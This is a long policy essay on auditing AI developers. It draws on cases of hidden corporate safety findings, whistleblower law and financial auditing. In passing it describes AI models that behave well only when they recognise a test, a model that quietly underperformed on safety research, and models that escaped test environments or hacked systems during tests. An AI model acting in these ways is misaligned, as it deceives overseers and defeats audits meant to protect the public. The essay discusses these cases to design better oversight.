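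Volkswagen's deception lasted nine years from the first design. It involved about 585,000 cars in the United States, and Schmidt (2016), in *Beyond a One-Time Scandal*, puts the worldwide total at about 11 million, mostly in Europe. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen’s Lack of Compliance* estimates that the excess pollution caused between 5 and 50 premature deaths a year in the United States, depending on how much the cars emitted and how deadly the emissions are. The scandal cost Volkswagen about $21 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

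### Meta's research on young users

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from Facebook, now called Meta. In a 2019 internal slide, Facebook employees wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure described girls who already had such issues, and that for most other problems, more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

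The leak seems to have made Meta more guarded. In September 2025 two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had since screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. He said a manager ordered the team to delete the recording. Meta rejected their account and said that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety.

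Court filings made public in November 2025 described an earlier study, Project Mercury. As Reuters reported, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to study the effects of giving up Facebook for a week. People who did so reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result, and one employee compared staying silent to what the tobacco companies had done. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That may be true, since people who know they have quit Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to, but researchers usually follow up a worrying result from a weak study with a stronger study.

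Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that Tennessee's attorney general told a jury in the state that the public "warning never came", despite what Meta's researchers had found. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports the company's side, given by a senior Meta data analyst. He said that Meta should not publish its user research because a well-known leak had shown him how people would misinterpret it. This worry is reasonable, and companies may well do less research if their findings can end up in court, but it also supports letting an auditor read the research in confidence.

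In August 2026, about a week into another trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for at least $12 billion and agreed to an audit, without admitting wrongdoing. Under the terms described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an auditor acceptable to both sides will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but can otherwise ignore the recommendations, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. The attorneys general had opened their investigation after the 2021 newspaper stories, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so Meta agreed to an auditor five years after the leak.

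The extent of the harm from Meta's products is still in dispute. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, a verdict the company has appealed (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). A judge in New Mexico ordered the company to pay $567 million, mostly for young people's treatment (Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). Neither decision measures how many teenagers Meta's products have harmed.

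### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used an exit agreement that could have helped to hide safety findings, though no hidden finding is known. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

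Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company papers from 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI released former staff from the promise and dropped it from its standard exit papers. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which alleged that OpenAI's agreements had also required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI has since published a policy on how staff can raise concerns.

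Nobody has shown that the agreements caused any harm. But an outsider who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI could not have known whether they were content or the agreements kept them silent.

### The methods, and what would have met them

In a paper audit, the simplest kind, the auditor reads documents the company supplies and interviews people the company chooses. Most of the methods companies used to suppress findings in these cases would have defeated an audit of this kind.

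**Not commissioning the study.** By 1960 the tobacco committee had still done no studies of smoke, so it had no results of its own to hide. An auditor who read only completed studies would miss this gap. To find it, the auditor would have to start from a list of hazards, check which study addressed each one, and have the power to order or run any missing test. Abandoned projects such as Mercury are easier to find because they leave budgets and contracts. Developers could also register safety studies before starting them, as leading medical journals have required for clinical trials since 2005.

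**Routing research through lawyers.** A company's communications with its lawyers about legal advice are usually privileged, which means that courts and investigators cannot demand them. Tobacco companies had lawyers choose and supervise some research projects partly for this reason. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, held that privilege did not cover messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings. Meta called the exchanges routine legal advice. An audit based only on the documents a company provides would miss anything the company withheld without saying so. Volkswagen's plea agreement offers one remedy. If the company and its court-imposed monitor could not agree over withheld material, the monitor could make Volkswagen describe it in writing to the US Department of Justice and state the legal grounds for withholding it. An audit law could go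 further and exclude test results from privilege entirely, on the grounds that they are facts rather than legal advice.

**Funding friendly science.** Companies that fund favorable research can mislead a paper auditor who counts published studies. In 1998, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Among authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of other authors. *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* explains that an industry's view can come to look like a scientific consensus because public funders stop paying for studies that would only confirm a well-established danger, while companies that want to raise doubts keep paying for theirs.

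People who knew how to suppress findings also moved between industries. In 1954 the tobacco committee hired the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research body, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. An auditor should ask for every study the company has paid for, published or not, along with the contracts and raw data. Gardner's contract alone would have been a warning, because it gave the sponsors control over publication.

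Companies can also influence expert panels. When the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reviewed supposedly less harmful tobacco products, it invited tobacco companies to contribute. The companies had their legal and regulatory staff prepare careful messages and were pleased with the report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*. An AI auditor who relies on briefings from a developer's policy team could be influenced in the same way.

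**Silencing staff.** An auditor who reviewed only documents could have found OpenAI's clause, but only by thinking to ask for the standard exit agreement. Volkswagen's engineers would have been harder to reach, because their supervisors decided who spoke to the regulator and what they said. The auditor needs to choose interviewees from the full staff list, include former employees, interview them without managers or company lawyers present, and obtain a written waiver of any confidentiality agreement. Copies of important test logs should also go to someone outside the company as the tests are run, so that a manager cannot later have every copy deleted.

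**Behaving well only under test.** Volkswagen's paperwork was in order and its cars passed every official test, so an audit of documents would have missed the fraud that road testing exposed. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine the model customers use, without warning and on ordinary tasks, and to confirm that it is the model the developer submitted for testing. The second check matters because developers can tune a special version for the test. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, that differed from the model it had released, and LMArena objected.

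Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise when it is being tested without anybody intending it. The developer's staff could then honestly report misleading results, and interviewing them would not reveal the problem.

**Attacking outside researchers.** The US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke came out two and a half years late, in December 1992. Landman and Glantz (2009) attribute the delay to political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris itself called "sand in the gears", though Glantz is hardly neutral, since he was one of the researchers the industry attacked. In 2021, Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had broken its privacy rules.

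An audit that only reviews documents would probably miss retaliation against outside researchers, because the company would not volunteer it and the researchers would not take part. An auditor can invite evidence from critics and check whether the company has sued them, cut off their access or complained to their employers. Legal protection for good-faith testing would help more, since outsiders look for problems all year and an annual audit cannot replace them.

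### What the known cases leave out

These cases became public because the suppression eventually failed. They show that large companies sometimes hide safety findings, and how they do it, but not how often. Ten known cases would imply 20 in total if half of all such cases come to light, but 500 if only one in fifty does. The known cases also don't show how many companies found a danger and reported it promptly, because that seldom makes news.

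The known cases are also a biased sample of the methods companies use. Lawsuits bring out documents, so the best-known cases are those in which somebody wrote something incriminating. Companies that never ran the study, or discussed it only aloud, are underrepresented. The time to discovery is misleading too, because any suppression that began in 2006 and will take 40 years to emerge is still secret. Volkswagen's nine years, compared with tobacco's four decades, are therefore weak evidence that suppression is now discovered sooner.

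Economists have tried to estimate how much financial fraud stays hidden. When Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had reason to look hard at the books. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used what emerged to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The figure may not carry over to safety, where much of the concealment is legal. But public companies' accounts face an outside audit every year and most safety research does not, so the share of hidden safety findings that comes to light could easily be lower.

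These cases give an auditor reason to check for each of these methods, but not to assume that a particular developer has used them. Some AI developers have published very unflattering findings. OpenAI, for example, reported that its own model had quietly done worse work on safety research.

### Aviation shares its bad news

Aviation has made it normal to report mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

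The Federal Aviation Administration then offered leniency to pilots who reported errors, but few of them trusted an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA confidential reports. NASA removes their names, looks for patterns and warns the industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

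The confidential reporting programme works partly because pilots share the danger with their passengers and gain little by hiding a near miss. It also collects reports from individuals, so no company has to approve them. A manufacturer with a product to sell has more to gain by hiding a problem, and confidential reporting did not prevent Boeing employees from misleading regulators about the 737 MAX.

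Staff at AI developers might use a similar scheme to report near misses, such as a model that briefly escaped its test environment. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. But the duty falls on the company, so its managers still decide what to call an incident.

### What whistleblowers add

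An auditor with full access to a large developer still has to choose which few of its millions of documents to read, and an employee can point to the right one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 large US corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had revealed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

Whistleblowers also need auditors, who can check whether leaked documents are typical. Meta could respond to Haugen's documents by calling them selective, and the public had no way to check. An auditor could have read the rest of the research and said whether the leaked slides were representative. In the Volkswagen case, regulators learned from road tests that something was wrong, and an employee who departed from the company's script told them what it was.

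California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain concerns, or to retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague able to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

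The Act covers dangers even when no law has been broken, which matters when few safety laws exist. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The Act also excludes contractors. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so findings like Meta's about teenagers would probably not qualify.

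New York's legislature removed a whistleblower clause from its frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, before passing it in June 2025. A federal whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover contractors as well as employees.

None of these protections offers a financial reward for coming forward. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may also attract weak claims that someone has to investigate.

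A safety researcher who takes a concern to an outside auditor, rather than to a manager or the attorney general, cannot rely on SB 53 for protection, because the Act does not list private auditors among those who can receive protected reports. A law that requires audits could close this gap by adding the auditor as a recipient of protected reports and requiring the developer to tell all its staff and contractors how to reach the auditor directly.

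## What to take from financial auditing

Company accounts raise much the same problem as AI safety claims, because managers know more than investors and gain from making the results look good. Many countries therefore require larger companies to have a yearly audit by an outside auditor, known as a statutory audit. Several proposals for AI audits borrow from this system. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects accounting firms.

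### How an audit of accounts works

The company prepares its own accounts, following accounting standards written by a separate body. The standards determine, for example, when a software company may count a three-year subscription as income. Without them, two honest companies could report very different profits from identical sales, and an auditor could not call either wrong.

The auditor first decides how big an error must be to matter to investors, a threshold called materiality. A common starting point is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million for a company that earns $100 million. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have warned since 1999 that a smaller error can still be material, for instance if it turns a loss into a profit.

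The auditor next tests the company's internal controls, the routines it uses to prevent and catch errors. Suppose two managers must approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor picks some of these payments and looks for both approvals. If the control works, the auditor can do less checking of the payments themselves.

Some direct checking is always necessary. Auditors count the stock in warehouses and write to banks and customers to confirm what the company says it holds or is owed. They cannot check everything, so they use sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items. A larger sample is less likely to mislead by chance. But according to older PCAOB guidance, an auditor can test every item and still miss a material error, perhaps because the procedure was wrong for the purpose. For example, matching every invoice to a delivery note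 will not expose a fraud if the same person forged both.

The audit firm then signs an opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, it must first obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. If it can't, it may object to particular items, call the accounts as a whole misleading, or decline to give an opinion. A listed company needs an acceptable opinion to meet its filing duties, so it usually corrects a material error before publishing. Much of the auditor's power comes from this requirement. An AI auditor would have no similar power unless the law made something developers need, such as permission to sell a model, depend on the audit opinion.

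US investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor for damages if the accounts it certified were materially false. To avoid liability, the auditor must show that it investigated reasonably. Individuals can be liable too. *SEC Approves New and Updated PCAOB Audit Standards* describes a 2024 change that lets the PCAOB hold people liable for negligence when they directly and substantially contribute to their firm's violations. Previously, the PCAOB had to show recklessness.

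### The checks inside the company

A company should already be checking itself before outside auditors arrive. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, describes these internal checks as "three lines". The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks. The second is risk managers and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors, who report to the board of directors. They examine whether everyone else is managing risk properly.

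Internal auditors can find what outsiders miss. At the US telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, a team under Cynthia Cooper found $3.8 billion of running costs that managers had recorded as investments, which inflated profits. The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed this. The finance chief asked Cooper to postpone her audit, but she was able to take the matter to the board's audit committee.

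At an AI developer, the research and product teams take the risks, and safety staff set limits and run evaluations, but the internal auditors are mostly missing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone gives developers assurance about their governance as a whole, rather than about particular models or security controls. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign someone to assess how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but it lets them decide who does the work.

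Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit function that could check whether a model's dangerous-capability tests reflect its real behaviour, whether the systems around the model would catch abuse or the theft of its weights, and whether managers can override a decision not to release it. Checks on the model give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date fastest. Checks on governance cost less and stay current longer. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, with different schedules for different risks, since developers have been releasing major models about every 110 days. The auditors would need logs, incident records, code and interviews with staff, and the most sensitive material could stay in a secure room.

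An internal audit function would improve on current practice at little cost, and an external auditor could build on its work. But it depends on a board that wants to know what it finds, and the board of a company dominated by its founder may not.

### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much testing to do with the help of a simple formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the other terms roughly as follows:

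- Inherent risk (IR) is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the risk that those controls will not prevent the misstatement or catch it in time.
- Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

The standard describes audit risk only as a "function" of these risks. Textbook accounts such as AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* multiply them, which is correct if each is the chance of failure given that the earlier safeguards have failed.

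Suppose inherent risk is 0.8, control risk is 0.5 and detection risk is 0.25. Audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10, a one in ten chance that a material misstatement exists and neither the company's controls nor the auditor catches it. If the auditor instead gives the company's controls no credit, control risk is 1, and detection risk must be halved to 0.125 to keep audit risk at 0.10.

An auditor who distrusts a company therefore has to test more, and in simple cases can calculate how much more. If 2% of the company's invoices are false, a random sample of 69 has about a 25% chance of including none of them. Reducing that chance to 12.5% takes 103 invoices, roughly 50% more. An auditor who also assumed the worst about inherent risk would need 114, so even total distrust of the company increases the sample by only about two-thirds, as long as the auditor can recognise a false invoice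 when they see one.

AI auditors often could not reduce detection risk just by running more tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, thousands more of the same kind will produce the same reassuring result. The PCAOB's standard allows for this problem by directing auditors to reduce detection risk through the nature and timing of their procedures as well as the amount.

The result also depends on the company correcting what the auditor finds. In the first example, a misstatement gets past the controls in 40 cases out of 100, and the auditor catches 30 of these and misses 10. If the company corrects the 30, all 100 sets of accounts receive a clean opinion and 10% of them are wrong. If it corrects none, the auditor gives a clean opinion in only 70 cases, and 10 of those, about 14%, are wrong. If the controls do nothing, the same calculation gives 10 wrong out of 30. AI developers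 cannot always fix a fault once they know about it, so an auditor who never refused them a clean opinion would deserve suspicion.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Accounting rules at the time allowed a company to leave such a partnership out of its accounts if outsiders had supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, and Enron designed deals to meet that threshold. In November 2001 it admitted that at least one partnership had fallen short of it, and cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million.

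Arthur Andersen had given Enron clean opinions throughout, although people at the firm knew of problems. Senior partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they talked about the finance chief's conflict of interest. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work after Enron complained about him. When the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

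Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash, supposedly held in trustee accounts in Asia, probably did not exist. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. Writing to a bank to confirm a client's balances is one of the most basic procedures in auditing, but the Financial Times reported that for three years EY had not done this for balances Wirecard said it held at a Singapore bank, and had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee.

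Enron's auditor knew about much of the problem and did not report it properly, while Wirecard's auditor, EY, did not find the fraud there. Official oversight did not make up for EY's lapse. In 2019, after the Financial Times published allegations of fraud at Wirecard, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned bets against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. In 2023, three years after Wirecard collapsed, the German audit overseer fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

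### Sarbanes-Oxley and the PCAOB

Before Enron collapsed, American auditors regulated themselves. The large firms reviewed each other's work, and Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen came out about a month after Enron went bankrupt. Congress ended this system in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, made it a serious crime to destroy audit records, and required larger listed companies to have an auditor report on their internal controls. It also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must now choose them.

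The Act also created the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards and punishes violations. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years. In 2025 its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

There is reasonable evidence that these inspections improved audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act, and that they tended to be the worse ones. Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail, differences that were absent before inspections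 began. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections had started, as they should if they trusted the figures more. These studies measure the quality and credibility of reporting, and none counts frauds prevented. Still, they are more encouraging than the research on chemical plants, where outside certification made no measurable difference. The obvious difference is that PCAOB inspectors have legal powers and examine the auditors' actual work.

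Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff learned from confidential PCAOB information which audits the inspectors would examine, and the firm then reworked some of the files. An overseer of AI auditors would have to guard its inspection plans against similar leaks.

The main published measure of audit quality is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For all inspected firms, the PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023. Jha gives later figures by type of firm:

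| Auditors inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

Even after more than 20 years of inspections, nearly a quarter of the inspected audits had a serious gap in the evidence. This rate probably overstates the problem across all audits, because inspectors tend to choose the riskier ones. A gap in the evidence also doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. The profession's own Center for Audit Quality points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that of 312 audits reviewed in 2025, only one led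 to a correction of published accounts.

Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) summarises an argument by Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, that inspectors concentrate on paperwork, and that the deficiency rates they reported rose while companies were correcting their accounts much less often. She may be right about the paperwork, but corrections reflect only the errors that somebody has found, so Wirecard would have looked fine on that measure until 2020.

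The sudden improvement in 2025 has raised a different suspicion, that it may not reflect better auditing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have given the Big Four a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%, and puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB had dated the previous year's four reports on the same day, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, possibly because firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. The blog post admits that this explanation is speculation. Rates also fell at small firms with little political influence, which fits either better auditing or a general softening of inspections. The PCAOB's chairman says his staff are still working out what produced the results. Internationally, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global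 uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that a survey of audit regulators has shown problems increasing since 2022.

The suspicion comes from recent events at the PCAOB. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and standards, replaced four of them in January 2026 and chose a retired EY partner as chairman, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB’s 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). Enforcement had already dropped. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 auditing cases before its previous chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight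 Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

The new leadership has also proposed looser rules on how audit firms manage quality, and it now names fewer of the companies whose auditors it disciplines. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that the chairman wants inspectors to use firms' own risk assessments in deciding where to look. He says this could allow more inspections, but it would also give the firms some influence over what inspectors see.

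The PCAOB has little legal protection from politicians. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that its members were too hard to remove, because the SEC needed good cause to dismiss them and the president needed good cause to dismiss SEC commissioners (PolicyRisk's *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*). Since then the SEC has been able to remove them at will. In June 2026 the Court ruled that presidents may fire the members of independent agencies (Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). A president who wanted a more lenient audit inspector could therefore probably get one by replacing the SEC's commissioners.

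Auditors are also challenging the PCAOB's funding and its power to try cases in-house. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the accountant who brought one of these suits remain anonymous, but did not rule on the constitutional questions. A U.S. body for AI modeled on the PCAOB would face the same legal problems.

### Where AI differs from accounts

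A financial auditor examines a year that has ended, so the facts under review no longer change. AI developers change their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards all the time, so an annual certificate like those in accounting would be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and look again after a major release or a serious incident.

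Financial auditors can also check a company's accounts with outsiders who have no reason to lie, such as its customers and banks. Wirecard's fraud could have ended years earlier if its auditor had written to the bank to confirm the company's deposits. Most evidence about an AI model stays inside the company that made it. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power a training run used, and customers could report incidents, but nobody outside the company can confirm what happened in an unpublished test.

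Materiality works for accounts because errors are measured in money and can be added up. If an auditor misses a few false invoices, the total will still be about right. The worst AI harms are rare and extreme, so one case that the sample misses may matter more than all the others together. Finding such cases by random sampling also takes very large samples. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, an auditor would need about 208,000 random conversations to reduce the chance of missing the failure to 12.5%, compared with 103 invoices in the earlier example. An AI auditor has to search for failures deliberately, with the help of people who attack the model, and cannot then use the sampling formulas to estimate how many remain.

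Investors can read a company's accounts, sell their shares if they dislike what they read, and sometimes sue the auditor. People harmed by an AI system, such as the owners of the systems that AI models hacked during tests in 2026, may never have dealt with its developer. American courts have long been reluctant to hold auditors liable for negligence to people they could not have identified in advance, because the liability could be almost unlimited. Under the same approach, a negligent AI auditor might owe the victims nothing. A legislature that wants liability to keep AI auditors careful would have to specify who can sue them.

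These differences mostly concern the testing. Financial auditing remains a good model for the arrangements around the tests, such as a signed opinion, a penalty for signing carelessly and a public body that inspects the auditors.

### Auditing before there are standards

AI has no counterpart to accounting standards, which is NetChoice's main objection to compulsory audits. *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026) put NetChoice's case to Illinois legislators in May. The bill would require annual audits of large frontier developers from January 2028, with penalties of up to $3 million. The audits would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos says frontier safety has no such standards and no certified auditors. She also complains that the bill's central terms are too vague to check. For example, the bill forbids releasing a model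 that poses "unreasonable" catastrophic risk but doesn't say whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable. She wants the state to study whether auditing is feasible before requiring it.

Auditors cannot certify compliance with a rule that nobody can interpret, but they can work with vague terms, and financial auditors do so every day. "Material" and "reasonable assurance" have no fixed numerical meaning in US law, but courts, regulators and auditors have made them usable by applying them to cases.

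The history of financial auditing also suggests that a duty to audit can come before auditing standards. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public in 1933. Accountants had some published guidance by then, but no binding rule required them to inspect a client's inventory. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Much of this was inventory that its auditor had never inspected. The profession issued its first formal statement on audit procedure in 1939, which made inventory checks normal practice, and adopted general auditing standards in 1948.

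This precedent supports both sides. It shows that compulsory audits can start without full standards, and that auditing reveals where standards are needed. But investors spent years relying on audits that left out a basic check, and the accountants of 1933 already had state licences and a long tradition of bookkeeping, both of which AI auditors lack.

Some standards are emerging. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body and the AI insurance firm AIUC that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai's company sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the market growing, but she criticizes how it works now. The September 2026 White House accord calls for outside assessments but does not define who is qualified to make them or what counts as independent, so two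 developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Accountants can already work without full standards. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, they carry out specified checks and report what they found, without giving an overall opinion. An AI auditor could do the same now for factual questions, such as whether the developer tested the model it sells and followed its own release procedure. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable is harder, and an auditor should not sign an opinion on it until somebody has set a standard. NetChoice's objection is a good reason to start with factual checks, but not to postpone all audits.

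### What people think an audit guarantees

A clean audit opinion means that the auditor has reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Many people believe it means that there is no fraud and that the company is healthy. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. A badly run company can receive a clean opinion if its accounts accurately show its poor results. When a company fails soon after a clean audit, people ask how the auditor could have missed the problem, but often the auditor never gave the assurance they had in mind.

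Public ignorance explains only part of the gap, although the profession has sometimes used it to excuse the whole. In a New Zealand study published in 1993, the accounting researcher Brenda Porter attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations, which is the part that educating the public would close. Half came from things that auditors could reasonably do but that their standards did not require, and the remaining 16% came from auditors falling short of existing standards.

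The gap could easily be wider for AI. Most people have some idea of what accounts are, but few could say what an audit of a safety framework covers, and many will take "audited" to mean "safe". Desai warns that customers may take a favourable report on a narrow set of controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Developers will have little reason to correct them.

Part of the remedy is for auditors to state the limits of their work in the opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A useful opinion would also name the version of the model, the hazards the auditor did and did not examine, and any evidence the developer refused to provide. The standards should then expand to cover whatever the public reasonably expects and auditors can check. Financial auditors had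 to learn this about fraud, which they long treated as largely outside their job. If an AI audit leaves out harm to children, for example, saying so will prevent a misunderstanding, but parents could still fairly ask why nobody checked.

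## Who should appoint and pay the auditor

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, independent directors have chosen the auditors of American listed companies, but the company still pays. Most plans for AI audits also have the developer pay, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Illinois's new audit law and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer hire its own auditor. Under these arrangements, an auditor who writes a critical report risks losing the client.

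In a hypothetical example, an audit firm earns $10 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If the firm writes a critical report, it has a 40% chance of losing the contract. An honest critical report would therefore cost it an average of $16 million in revenue (0.4 × $40 million), not counting what it would save by no longer doing the work. The firm also has reasons to be honest, including its reputation and the law. The best evidence on which incentives are usually stronger comes from factories in western India.

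### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution, ordered the more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

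By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

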